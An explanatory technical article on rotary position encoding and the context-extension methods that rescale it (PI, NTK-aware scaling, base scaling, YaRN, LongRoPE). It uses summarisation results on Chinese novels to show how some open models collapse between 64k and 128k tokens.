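# Why context-extension methods can collapse at 64k to 128k tokens

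## How does a language model keep track of token positions?

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Training on very long sequences is difficult, so developers often train a model on shorter ones first and adapt it to longer ones afterwards, a trade-off that Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*. This adaptation is called context extension. Its best-known methods rescale the model's position encoding, the part of the calculation that records each token's place in the sequence.

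Some adapted models work at one length and fail completely at a larger one. *CNNSum* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models summarise excerpts from Chinese novels. Yi-1.5-34B-32K, an open model with a stated limit of 32k tokens, scored 10.5 on excerpts of about 32k tokens and 0.1 on excerpts of about 128k. The score is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a reference summary. Failed outputs from the models tested included summaries that got stuck on one sentence, passages copied from the novel until the output limit, and meaningless repetition from the start.

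They mainly blame token positions larger than any used in training, which they write may break the attention mechanism. This is a hypothesis, because they inspected the model's outputs and not its attention. Judging it requires knowing what attention computes and how position enters the computation.

### Tokens and attention

A text's token count depends on the model because each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Tokenizers differ a good deal in how finely they cut Chinese. The longest excerpts in *CNNSum* average 128,751 tokens for the Yi models, 124,995 for Qwen2.5 and 155,339 for Llama 3.1. *CNNSum* uses k for 1,024, so 128k means 131,072 tokens. All of these excerpts are within that limit with Qwen2.5's tokenizer, but all exceed it with Llama 3.1's.

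The Transformer, the architecture behind these models, comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Its central operation is attention, which lets each token draw information from other tokens. The model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and multiplies it by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. To find out how much token m should draw from token n, it takes the dot product of m's query with n's key, that is, it multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

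score(m, n) = (qₘ · kₙ) / √d

Here d is the number of coordinates in a query or key. The dot product is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range. If the coordinates were independent random numbers with variance 1, the dot product would have variance d, so without the division, a large d would make the scores so large that training would hardly progress.

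A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

weight(m, n) = exp(score(m, n)) / Σⱼ exp(score(m, j))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. However many tokens take part, their weights are all above zero and add up to 1. Because the weights depend exponentially on the scores, raising one score by 5 multiplies that token's weight, relative to the others, by about 148. The output for token m is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

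A model that writes text one token at a time must not look ahead. It therefore applies a causal mask, which sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity and so gives them zero weight. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own learned matrices. LLaMA 7B, a model that Meta released in 2023, splits vectors of 4,096 coordinates into 32 heads, so d is 128 in each.

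### Why order needs an encoding

The letters m and n in the score only label the tokens, whose positions do not enter the calculation. As Li (2026) explains in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, shuffling the input of an attention layer that has no position information shuffles the output in the same way and changes nothing else. Such a layer would produce the same output for "dog" in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The causal mask helps somewhat because it separates earlier tokens from later ones, but Li notes that it gives no fine measure of distance.

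Vaswani and colleagues solved this by adding a pattern of sines and cosines, computed from the token's position, to each token's vector. They also tried learned position vectors and got nearly identical results. They preferred the sines and cosines because the formula can be computed for positions beyond the longest training sequence, and they thought the model might then handle longer sequences too.

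*Train Short, Test Long* (2021) found little support for that hope. With the sine-and-cosine encoding, a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, nearly doubled from 19.34 to 38.24 as inputs grew from 1,024 to 1,724 tokens.

### Rotary position embedding

Most open models since 2022 use a different encoding, rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*. Practitioners adopted it partly because it performed well in tests. *Rotary Embeddings*, a 2021 post by the open research group EleutherAI, compared encodings in models of about 1.4 billion parameters and found a lower perplexity with RoPE (8.78) than with a learned relative encoding (9.23) or learned absolute positions (9.39). One exception is Kimi K3, a 2026 model that Li lists as having no explicit position encoding in its attention layers.

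RoPE adds nothing to the token's vector. It rotates the query and the key. The d coordinates of each form d/2 rotary pairs, numbered i = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to d/2 − 1, and one can draw each pair as an arrow in a plane. For a token at position m, RoPE turns the arrow of pair i by the angle

m · θᵢ, where θᵢ = b^(−2i/d)

The constant b is the base, which is 10,000 in the original design. Pair 0 turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and each pair after that turns a little more slowly than the last. The values aren't rotated, because position has to affect how much a token contributes without changing the content it contributes.

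Rotation is useful here because of what it does to the dot product. Take pair i alone. Let |qᵢ| and |kᵢ| be the lengths of the query's and the key's arrows and φᵢ the angle between them before any rotation. RoPE turns the query's arrow by mθᵢ and the key's by nθᵢ, so the angle between them becomes φᵢ + (m − n)θᵢ. The arrows keep their lengths. Adding up all pairs gives

qₘ · kₙ = Σᵢ |qᵢ| |kᵢ| cos(φᵢ + (m − n)θᵢ)

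Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) write the same sum in sines and cosines in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*. The lengths and φᵢ come from the content of the two tokens, and the positions enter only through their difference. EleutherAI explains that if both tokens move 500 places down the text, both arrows turn by the same extra amount, so the angle between them doesn't change. A single rotated query still depends on its absolute position, but that dependence cancels in the dot product with a key.

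Su and colleagues also claim that under RoPE the link between tokens weakens with distance, but this is at most a tendency. Each term in the sum is a cosine, which falls and rises again as the distance grows, and Li points out that a given query and key are not guaranteed a lower score at a larger distance.

### Fast pairs and slow pairs

The wavelength of a rotary pair is the number of tokens over which it completes one full turn. A full turn is 2π radians and pair i covers θᵢ radians per token, so the wavelength is

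λᵢ = 2π / θᵢ = 2π · b^(2i/d)

Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) define it this way in *YaRN*, a paper on one of the rescaling methods. Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, has heads with d = 128, a base of 10,000 and a pretraining length of 4,096 tokens. Its 64 pairs cover a very wide range of speeds, as a few of them show:

| Pair i | Wavelength in tokens | Turns within 4,096 tokens | Turns within 131,072 tokens |
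|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 | 20,861 |
| 16 | 63 | 65 | 2,086 |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 | 209 |
| 48 | 6,283 | 0.65 | 21 |
| 63 | about 54,400 | 0.075 | 2.4 |

Li compares such pairs to clocks running at different speeds. A fast clock separates neighbouring tokens, but its reading repeats every few tokens. A slow clock's reading barely changes between neighbouring tokens, but it can be used to distinguish a distance of 500 tokens from one of 3,000. Together, the clocks distinguish far more distances than any of them could alone.

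The slowest pair rotates only 27 degrees, about 7.5% of a turn, in 4,096 tokens. If a query and a key point the same way in this pair before rotation, the cosine in the formula above falls only from 1 at distance zero to 0.89 at 4,096 tokens. At a distance of 27,200 tokens it would be −1. Pretraining on 4,096-token sequences includes no example of the pair contributing in that way. The fastest pair completes hundreds of turns within 4,096 tokens, so pretraining covers its whole circle.

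If a pair never completes a turn, every distance from the first token has its own angle. Peng and colleagues presume, without demonstrating it, that the network could therefore use that pair to work out a token's absolute position, even though RoPE is nominally a relative encoding. If they are right, slow and fast pairs carry different kinds of information, and a method that stretches both equally may damage one of them.

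Developers choose the base. A larger base slows the rotations, most of all in the pairs that already rotate slowly. Developers have moved to values well above 10,000, and Li's survey lists 500,000 for Llama 3 and 10 million for Qwen3.6.

### Window, training length and working length

RoPE's formula gives an angle for any position, so software can run a model on inputs of almost any length that fits in memory. The output may still be poor, so it helps to distinguish three lengths.

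The context window is the longest input that a model is said to accept, as given in its name or documentation. The training length is the longest sequence that the model saw in a given stage of training, so a model extended by further training has more than one training length. For example, Peng and colleagues took Llama 2, which was pretrained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, fine-tuned it (trained it further) for a few hundred steps on segments of 64k tokens, and presented it as a model for 128k. For such a model, "beyond its training length" is ambiguous unless the stage is named.

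A model's working length is the length up to which it still does its task properly. Only testing can reveal it, and it may be shorter or longer than the context window. InternLM2.5-20B-Chat has a default window of 32k, yet Wei and colleagues found that it scored 18.9 at 16k and still 14.2 at 128k. LWM-Text-1M accepts a million tokens but scored only 3.3 at 16k and 1.1 at 128k. Because it is this weak even on the shortest texts, its main problem is unlikely to be length and seems more likely to be poor command of Chinese. It descends from Llama 2, whose tokenizer needs about twice as many tokens for Chinese as Yi's does.

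Models with unmodified RoPE can fail badly at extrapolation, which means processing inputs longer than those they were trained on. Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA 7B, pretrained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, on a collection of books. Its perplexity was 7.20 at 2,048 tokens and above 1,000 at 4,096, which is about what an untrained model would score. They also report that such a model can fail to use nearby text, since it cannot answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence is at position 2,900. That distance of 100 tokens is well within the trained range, so the presence of other, more distant tokens must be causing the failure.

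Context extension raises the limit on context length but doesn't remove it. Lu and colleagues used several methods to extend the same Llama 2 model from 4k to 32k tokens. They found that methods that fine-tune the model and keep full attention generally work within the extended range, but going beyond it remains difficult.

In a gradual decline, a model's quality falls modestly with each increase in input length and the output stays usable. In a collapse, quality falls steeply beyond some length and the output becomes nearly useless. GLM4-9B-Chat-1M declined gradually in *CNNSum*, scoring 19.0, 17.9, 16.5 and 15.4 at 16k, 32k, 64k and 128k tokens. Some decline is expected because a longer novel has more plot to fit into a summary of nearly the same size. Using RoPE does not by itself determine whether a model declines gradually or collapses. In *Train Short, Test Long*, the perplexity of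 a model with RoPE rose only from 19.33 to 25.66 between 1,024 and 1,724 tokens. This was a far smaller deterioration than LLaMA 7B's breakdown, although that table covers a smaller relative increase in length.

Yi-1.5-34B-32K scored 11.6, 10.5, 9.6 and 0.1 at the same four lengths. It did nearly as well at 64k, twice its stated window, as at 32k, but collapsed somewhere between 64k and 128k.

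## How do context-extension methods stretch the position encoding?

Context-extension methods shrink either the position m or the speed θᵢ in RoPE's rotation angle m · θᵢ, so that a long input produces angles closer to those in pretraining. They differ mainly in which dimension pairs they slow down and by how much.

Let L be the training length and L′ the length the developer wants. The scale factor is s = L′/L. The running example is the Llama 2 head described earlier (d = 128, b = 10,000, L = 4,096), extended to 65,536 tokens (64k), so s = 16. Stretching a pair by 16 means making it rotate 16 times more slowly, which makes its wavelength 16 times as long.

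### Position interpolation

Position interpolation (PI) divides every position by s before computing the rotation:

angle of pair i = (m / s) · θᵢ

Chen and colleagues published position interpolation (PI) in June 2023, and a developer known as kaiokendev described the same idea in a blog post at about the same time. In the example, PI divides every position by 16, so token 65,536 moves to position 4,096 and neighbouring tokens are 1/16 of a position apart. The formula also works for fractional positions, and all distances now fall within the pretraining range. But PI also slows the rotation of all 64 pairs by a factor of 16, so the fastest pair rotates only 3.6 degrees from one token to the next instead of 57.

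Chen and colleagues justified this with a mathematical argument. The attention score between two tokens is a sum of waves in the distance between them. Such a sum can stay between about −1 and 1 for all distances up to 2,048 and then go beyond 8,000, as they showed by fitting one to random points. Between two neighbouring whole-number distances, however, it cannot stray far from a straight line. They proved that the deviation is at most

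d · H / (32 ln b)

where H is the largest product of query length and key length in any pair. For d = 128 and b = 10,000 this is 0.43 H. The corresponding limit for extrapolation is about 600 times larger. Both figures are worst cases, though, and the theorem doesn't cover whether a model can still distinguish tokens that are 1/16 of a position apart. Peng and colleagues found the bound insufficient for predicting how models react to rescaling.

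PI needs fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues stretched LLaMA 7B from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, its perplexity on books was 112 before fine-tuning, 7.05 after 200 steps and 6.83 after 1,000. They also tested passkey retrieval, in which the model must find a five-digit number hidden in repetitive filler text. A model passed at a given distance if it found the number at least 20% of the time. After 200 steps, PI models with windows of up to 32,768 tokens passed at every distance within their windows. Without PI, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on longer texts raised the longest passing distance only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

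The stretched models got worse at short tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 64.7% in the version stretched to 32,768 tokens. Chen and colleagues also tested summarisation. After further fine-tuning for the task, their 16k model scored a ROUGE-L of 29.5 on government reports cut to 15,000 tokens, while the best model they listed scored 33.8.

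### NTK-aware scaling

A Reddit user called bloc97 proposed a different approach in 2023, which is to leave the positions alone and raise the base:

b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2))

The exponent comes from two requirements that Peng and colleagues spell out. The fastest pair should keep its speed, and the slowest should slow down exactly as much as under PI. Changing the base meets the first requirement automatically, because pair 0 has the speed b⁰ = 1 whatever the base. The slowest pair has the wavelength 2π · b^((d−2)/d), so the second requirement is

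b′^((d−2)/d) = s · b^((d−2)/d)

and solving for b′ gives the formula. In the example the base rises from 10,000 to about 167,000. Pair i is stretched by s^(2i/(d−2)), which is 1 for pair 0, 4.1 for pair 32 and 16 for pair 63.

NTK-aware scaling is named after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how neural networks learn. According to this theory, a network has trouble learning fine detail from an input with few dimensions, such as a position, unless the encoding includes components that change quickly. PI slows these components down, while NTK-aware scaling leaves them mostly unchanged.

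NTK-aware scaling is weakest for the pairs just below the slowest. Pair 48 completes 0.65 of a turn in 4,096 tokens. The method stretches it by only 8.3, so at 65,536 tokens it has made 1.26 turns and passed through angles it never reached in pretraining. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *LongRoPE2* that the formula stretches too little, which makes perplexity rise before the target length. They prefer a variant that chooses the base so that every pair with an incomplete turn is stretched by at least s. In the example, this requires a base of about 515,000, three times the original recommendation.

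Peng and colleagues concede that NTK-aware scaling needs an s higher than the desired extension, and that finding the best base usually takes trial and error. *MrRoPE* (2026) later reported results consistent with the first point, after applying the method with s = 16 to the chat version of Llama 2 7B without training. Perplexity was 6.73 at 4k and 7.11 at 32k, but above 10 at 64k, the length for which the formula had set the base.

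The method was attractive mainly because it worked without fine-tuning, at least for modest extensions. *LongRoPE* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual limit at four times the original length.

### Base scaling

Base scaling, also called ABF for "adjusted base frequency", makes the same kind of change but doesn't derive the base from s. The developer picks a much larger base B, so that θᵢ = B^(−2i/d), and trains the model with it for a long time. In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) raised Llama 2's base from 10,000 to 500,000 and continued pretraining on 400 billion tokens. They trained the smaller models on sequences of 32,768 tokens and the larger ones on sequences of 16,384. The new base again leaves pair 0 unchanged and stretches the slowest pair by a factor of about 47.

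Xiong and colleagues first trained on long sequences without changing RoPE's base, but the model could not attend beyond roughly 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, which they attributed to RoPE weakening the attention scores of distant tokens. To compare remedies, they trained several 7B versions on 80 billion tokens each. Position interpolation (PI) and a larger base (ABF) hardly differed in perplexity on books, at 6.341 and 6.323, compared with 6.548 for unmodified RoPE. But when the models had to repeat the first sentence of their input, only the one with ABF kept its performance up to 32,768 tokens. All the modified versions had perfect passkey scores, and Xiong and colleagues considered that test too easy to be informative.

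They suspect that ABF did better because it keeps neighbouring positions further apart. Their measure of this spacing is about 0.076 for ABF with a base of 500,000 and 0.027 for PI with s = 4. By the same formula, PI with s = 16 would give about 0.007.

*Code Llama* (2023), the report on Meta's models for programming, describes a similar step, with fine-tuning on sequences of 16,384 tokens. Peng and colleagues give the new base as 1 million and class the method as NTK-aware scaling with a hand-picked base. They measured a perplexity of 2.54 for the 7B version at 98,304 tokens, six times its fine-tuning length, and 2.71 at 131,072. The 7B model was less consistent at retrieval, with accuracy ranging from 100% down to 3.1% in a key-retrieval test in *Code Llama*, depending on input length and key position.

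### YaRN

YaRN, short for "Yet another RoPE extensioN method", treats fast and slow pairs by separate rules. Peng and colleagues first count how many turns each pair makes within the training length:

rᵢ = L / λᵢ

They then sort the pairs by two thresholds, which they set at 1 and 32 for the Llama models after experiments. A pair with more than 32 turns keeps its speed. A pair with less than one turn gets the full PI treatment, so its speed becomes θᵢ/s. For the pairs in between, a ramp γ mixes the two speeds:

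γᵢ = (rᵢ − 1) / (32 − 1)

new θᵢ = (1 − γᵢ) · θᵢ/s + γᵢ · θᵢ

In the example, the method leaves pairs 0 to 20 unchanged, stretches pairs 46 to 63 by a factor of 16, and stretches the 25 pairs between them by intermediate amounts. Pair 32 makes 6.5 turns, so γ is 0.18 and the pair is stretched by a factor of 4.4. On its own, this part of the method is called NTK-by-parts.

The second part sharpens attention, that is, it concentrates the weights on the highest-scoring tokens. YaRN multiplies every query and every key by

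1 + 0.1 ln s

which is 1.28 for s = 16. Since the score is a product of query and key, it grows by the square of this, 1.63. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, which gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 before, now give 0.81, 0.16 and 0.03. Peng and colleagues found the formula by fitting a curve to the values that gave the lowest perplexity in four LLaMA models. It costs nothing at run time, because software can build the factor into the stored rotations.

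The four methods stretch the pairs of the example by these factors:

| Pair i | Turns within 4,096 tokens | PI | NTK-aware | YaRN | ABF with base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 652 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 65 | 16 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 32 | 6.5 | 16 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| 48 | 0.65 | 16 | 8.3 | 16 | 19 |
| 63 | 0.075 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 47 |

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA 7B, stretched from 2k to 32k tokens (again s = 16). The test texts came from Proof-pile, a collection of mathematical writing. At 32,768 tokens they found the following perplexities:

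| Method | Without fine-tuning | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PI | above 100 | 3.57 |
| NTK-aware | above 10 | 8.49 |
| NTK-by-parts | above 10 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 3.45 | 2.77 |

YaRN adds only attention sharpening to NTK-by-parts. The sharpening made a very large difference before fine-tuning and almost none afterward, so the model can apparently learn most of the adjustment. After fine-tuning, NTK-aware scaling did better than PI at every length up to 16,384 tokens and failed only at the target length.

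Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models on 64k-token segments. After 400 steps with a scale factor of s = 16, which extends the context from 4k to 64k tokens, the 7B model's perplexity on Proof-pile fell from 3.51 at 8,192 tokens to 2.42 at 65,536, then jumped above 10 at 131,072. The model found the passkey in 96.3% of trials up to 64k. After another 200 steps with s = 32, its perplexity was 2.37 at 131,072 tokens, and it found the passkey in 99.4% of trials up to 128k. In these tests, the working range therefore followed the scale factor more closely than the length of the fine-tuning texts.

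Whether YaRN outperforms PI without fine-tuning depends on the text. When Ding and colleagues stretched Llama 2 7B to 16,384 tokens without fine-tuning, perplexity on Proof-pile was 3.25 with YaRN and 4.93 with PI. On books, PI did better, with a perplexity of 20.49 compared with 87.89 for YaRN.

### Dynamic scaling

With a fixed s, the model uses stretched rotations even for a short question. Dynamic scaling avoids this by computing s anew from the current input length l:

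s = max(1, l / L)

In the example, s is 1 for an input of 3,000 tokens, so the encoding is unchanged. At 8,192 tokens s is 2, and it reaches 16 only at 65,536. This rule works with any formula that contains s. Its combination with NTK-aware scaling, called Dynamic NTK, also first appeared on Reddit, and Qwen 7B adopted it.

Dynamic scaling requires no training, but it complicates key caching. During generation, a model normally stores the keys of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Each new token changes s, which changes the rotation of all earlier keys, so the software has to store the keys unrotated.

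Peng and colleagues write that Dynamic NTK works "exceptionally well" on models without fine-tuning, but the experiment they cite tested dynamic versions of PI and YaRN instead. In their comparison on LLaMA 7B, the perplexity of Dynamic NTK rose from 4.05 at 2,048 tokens to 5.97 at 4,096 and above 10 at 8,192, while dynamic YaRN stayed at or below 4.05 up to 32,768. Ding and colleagues measured a much lower perplexity for Dynamic NTK with Llama 2 7B on Proof-pile, 3.87 at 16,384 tokens, so the older LLaMA figures may not be typical.

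### Searching for the factors

LongRoPE (Ding et al.) uses evolutionary search, rather than a fixed formula, to choose a stretch factor between 1 and 1.25 · s for each pair. The search starts from the factors used by PI, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN, changes them at random, and keeps the sets that give the model the lowest perplexity. A slower pair's factor must be at least as large as a faster pair's. Models tend to give the first tokens of the input a lot of attention, so the search also chooses how many of them, from 0 to 256, keep their original rotation.

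Their results for Llama 2 7B stretched to 64k match the running example. Without fine-tuning, perplexity on Proof-pile was 72.54 with PI, 4.15 with YaRN and 3.22 with the searched factors. After fine-tuning, the three were nearly equal, at 2.44, 2.42 and 2.36. They also fine-tuned a model at up to 256k tokens, then searched again for factors that stretched it eightfold, to 2,048k, without more training. This model found the passkey in at least 90% of trials at all lengths up to 2,048k. It uses separate factors for inputs under 8k because stretching this far worsens performance on short texts.

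In LongRoPE2, Shang and colleagues changed what the search optimises. Average perplexity counts every token equally, although few tokens in a book depend on text 100,000 tokens earlier. They therefore planted a piece of text at the start of a long document, prompted the model to repeat it at the end, and measured perplexity only on the answer's tokens. The search covers factors between s and 2s for the slow pairs. They think these pairs need more than s because training texts contain few long-range connections, which leaves the pairs undertrained even at angles that occurred in training. For Llama 3 8B, the search began this stronger stretching at pair 30, whereas a simple count of turns would have given pair 35.

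LongRoPE2 then trains on short texts with the original rotations and on long texts with the stretched ones. Li writes this mixed training as a weighted sum of two losses. Shang and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B reached a working length of 128k tokens after training on 10 billion tokens this way, and kept over 98.5% of its short-text performance.

### What the early tests could detect

The results for PI, NTK-aware scaling, ABF and YaRN are dated, coming mostly from 2023 models pretrained with context windows of 2k or 4k tokens. They explain why developers adopted these methods, but most of them are perplexities and passkey scores, which are weak evidence about whether a model can summarise a novel at 128k tokens.

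A model can achieve a low perplexity mainly by using nearby text. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) shows this with arithmetic tasks. At 16,384 tokens, PI lowered the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from over 100 to about 15. On the answer tokens alone, however, perplexity was about 16, worse than the 10 that guessing digits at random would give. Perplexity can also understate what a model can do. Peng and colleagues found that the perplexity of Code Llama 13B rose beyond 100k tokens, although the model could still retrieve a passkey at 128k. But passkey retrieval only requires the model to find and copy one conspicuous number, while a summary draws on events from the entire text.

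### Models whose base is already higher

The original experiments with PI, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN started from a base of 10,000 and a single pretraining length. Developers now often use the methods in sequence. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Qwen3 reaches 32k tokens by base scaling with further training, then 128k with YaRN and a method that divides attention into chunks. The first step can raise the base substantially. In the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), the base rises from 50,000 to 1 million as the training context grows from 4k to 32k tokens.

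The formulas take the base b and the training length L as variables, so a developer can insert the raised base and the latest training length. The scale factor s is then relative to that length, which means going from 32k to 128k takes only s = 4, even if pretraining began at 4k.

The starting point still differs from the Llama 2 example. In a head with d = 128, a base of 1 million and a training length of 32,768 tokens, 24 pairs never complete a turn, compared with 18 for Llama 2. The slowest pair rotates only 2.3 degrees over the training length, compared with 27. With s = 4, YaRN stretches those 24 pairs by a factor of 4 and multiplies queries and keys by 1.14. The model has already learned to work with slow rotations over long texts. However, Peng and colleagues fitted YaRN's sharpening formula and thresholds to models with a base of 10,000, and they advise tuning the thresholds for each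 case.

The NTK-aware rule also needs care, because it can give a base that is too small. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) applied it to Llama 3, which has a base of 500,000. For training at 64k tokens, the rule gave about 4 million, but 8 million worked better. For a further extension to 512k, it gave 64 million, but bases of 128 million and more worked better. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) used the rule to extend a model that reads both images and text from 32k to 128k, raising the base from 1 million to 4 million. That study found a moderate increase sufficient.

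## What happens when models summarise novels of 16k to 128k tokens?

Wei and colleagues built *CNNSum* because there was little Chinese material for testing summaries of very long texts. The newer Chinese datasets for long summarisation stopped at about 6k, and there was a high risk that models had already seen the older book-length collections in training. *CNNSum* contains 695 excerpts in four length groups. The team first tested 32 models as released, then fine-tuned two small models with several scalings of RoPE. The fine-tuning matters more here because it changes the scaling while keeping the model and training data the same.

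### The novels and the reference summaries

The excerpts come from Chinese novels with clear chapters, many of them web serials. The team left out short-story collections and books without a main storyline, because their later chapters depend little on earlier ones. To find novels that might be in models' training data, the team had Qwen2-72B-Instruct summarise random chapters from 103 books and dropped the 27 that it recognised. They also removed passages where web serial writers ask readers for votes or apologise for a late instalment.

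Each excerpt is a run of consecutive whole chapters, measured in tokens of the Yi models:

| Group | Permitted length | Mean length in tokens | Excerpts | Source books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 12k to 18k | 15,721 | 190 | 76 |
| 32k | 26k to 34k | 31,844 | 195 | 71 |
| 64k | 54k to 66k | 64,303 | 200 | 60 |
| 128k | 112k to 130k | 128,751 | 110 | 45 |

Most excerpts are close to the target length. In the 128k group, three quarters have at least 128,673 tokens, so scores for this group describe performance at about 128k. This group draws on fewer books because short novels cannot supply excerpts that long, so a drop in scores between 16k and 128k may be due in small part to the change of books.

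Wei and colleagues also checked the excerpts for long-range connections using ProLong, a method that scores how strongly parts of a text depend on distant parts. The 16k group averaged 951 and the 32k group 774, compared with 613 for another Chinese summarisation dataset with texts of about 9k tokens. The check covered only these two groups and used windows of up to 32k tokens, so it did not measure connections across 64k or 128k tokens.

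Because writing a reference summary of a 128k excerpt from scratch would take a person a very long time, the team had commercial models write a synopsis of each chapter. 23 human experts then selected the important events and merged them into one summary. When synopses conflicted, the experts had a model find the passage in the novel and made the correction by hand. They had to write in their own words and leave out commentary. The limit was 500 words for the two shorter groups and 600 for the two longer ones. A second expert also reviewed every summary in the longer groups. This division of labour is sensible, but an event missing from a synopsis had little chance of reaching the reference.

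Chinese text has no spaces between words, so a program splits the model's output and the reference into words before ROUGE-L compares them. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and scores its length relative to the lengths of the two texts. Identical texts score 100. Two good summaries of the same novel differ in wording and in their choice of events, so realistic scores are much lower. The best model in the study scored 22.4.

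### Thirty-two models as released

Models could write up to 400 tokens for the two shorter groups and 500 for the longer ones. The open models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Each score below is the average of two runs, one with the instruction before the novel and one with it after.

Four commercial models provide a baseline for ordinary decline, with scores falling 24% to 33% between 16k and 128k without a sudden drop. Moonshot-v1 fell from 22.4 to 15.2, Qwen-plus from 20.5 to 14.8, Doubao-pro from 19.6 to 13.2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 19.3 to 14.6. Gemini's figures cover fewer excerpts because its content filter blocked 29% of the samples. GPT-4o scored only 15.5 at 16k and 12.5 at 64k, and could not process the 128k excerpts because they exceed its context window when counted in its own tokens. Wei and colleagues attribute its low scores to short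 summaries with a lot of commentary on the plot. The references may also have put it at a slight disadvantage, since the chapter synopses came from models in the Qwen, Doubao, Moonshot and Gemini families.

Among the 26 open models the range is much wider:

| Model | Stated window | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | Loss from 16k to 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B-Chat-1M | 1M | 19.0 | 17.9 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 19% |
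| InternLM2.5-20B-Chat | 32k | 18.9 | 17.3 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 32k | 19.6 | 17.6 | 13.6 | 13.4 | 32% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 128k | 15.6 | 14.3 | 12.8 | 9.9 | 37% |
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | 32k | 15.7 | 14.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 73% |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 128k | 16.2 | 14.0 | 11.3 | 3.5 | 78% |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 32k | 15.1 | 13.6 | 10.3 | 2.7 | 82% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 4k | 13.5 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 84% |
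| Yi-1.5-34B-32K | 32k | 11.6 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat-16K | 16k | 13.8 | 12.3 | 10.9 | 0 | 100% |

The first three models stay within the range of the commercial ones, and Llama 3.1 falls slightly below it. The others collapse at different lengths. Yi-6B-Chat has lost half its score by 32k, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat collapses between 32k and 64k, and the remaining four collapse between 64k and 128k. Larger size does not prevent collapse, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 collapses earlier than the 7-billion-parameter version. Size also made little difference between models that worked properly, with InternLM2.5-7B-Chat-1M reaching 94% of the average score of InternLM2.5-20B-Chat.

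The stated window is only a rough guide. Ministral has a 128k window, but its tokenizer splits Chinese more finely, so the longest excerpts come to roughly 170,000 of its tokens. InternLM2.5-20B-Chat appears to work at four times its window, but the study left on Dynamic NTK, which the model applies by default. The Qwen instruction models offer YaRN as an option for long inputs, but the study left it off for consistency. The table therefore compares models as their developers shipped them and can't show which scaling method is better.

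A model can also score steadily while writing poor summaries. Yi-34B-200K's score fell only from 12.1 to 10.0, but Wei and colleagues read its outputs and found that it generally produced one sentence, half a sentence or meaningless repetition. The larger Llama 3.1 without instruction training scored 12.2, 8.9, 6.9 and 7.5. These erratic scores do not count as a collapse, because the model had trouble with the task at every length.

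### What the broken outputs look like

Wei and colleagues sorted the failed outputs into six types, and their appendix prints examples of most. They give no frequencies.

In the first type, the summary starts normally and then, at some random point, begins repeating a sentence or passage. InternLM2.5-20B-Chat did this with one 128k excerpt, despite averaging 14.2 at that length. It described how the hero moved to another city and started a business, listed the women he had met, and then repeated the same five names until it reached the output limit. The version without chat training summarised the same excerpt normally.

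In the second type, the model completes a summary but fails to stop. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat-16K summarised a 32k excerpt, then added an unrequested reminder that summaries should be concise and stay under 100 characters. It then wrote a shorter summary and kept repeating the reminder and that shorter summary.

The third type is copying. Qwen1.5-7B reproduced passages of the novel, including dialogue, until the limit cut it off. The fourth is ignoring the instruction and writing something else. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, for example, generated a new task, which was to produce the last sentence of each paragraph. It then wrote numbered lines about the hero's reactions, and the lines were identical from the sixth on.

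In the fifth type, the output fails from the first word. Llama3.1-8B repeatedly printed "summary:". The sixth type is any combination of the other five. The numbered lines from Qwen2-72B-Instruct would qualify, since the model starts with the wrong task and ends in a loop.

Greedy decoding accounts for part of the repetition, as the study acknowledges. Once repetition makes further repetition the most probable continuation, a model that always picks the most probable token cannot stop repeating. But greedy decoding doesn't explain why loops become so much more common with length, because the decoding was the same for all groups.

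Several of these examples come from 32k excerpts, and Qwen1.5-7B copied from novels even at lengths within its context window when the instruction came before the text. A model may therefore produce broken output because it fails to follow the instruction, even when its position encoding works. Fine-tuning on summarisation largely removes this problem, so the second half of the study is a better test of the effect of length.

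### Fine-tuning on short excerpts joined together

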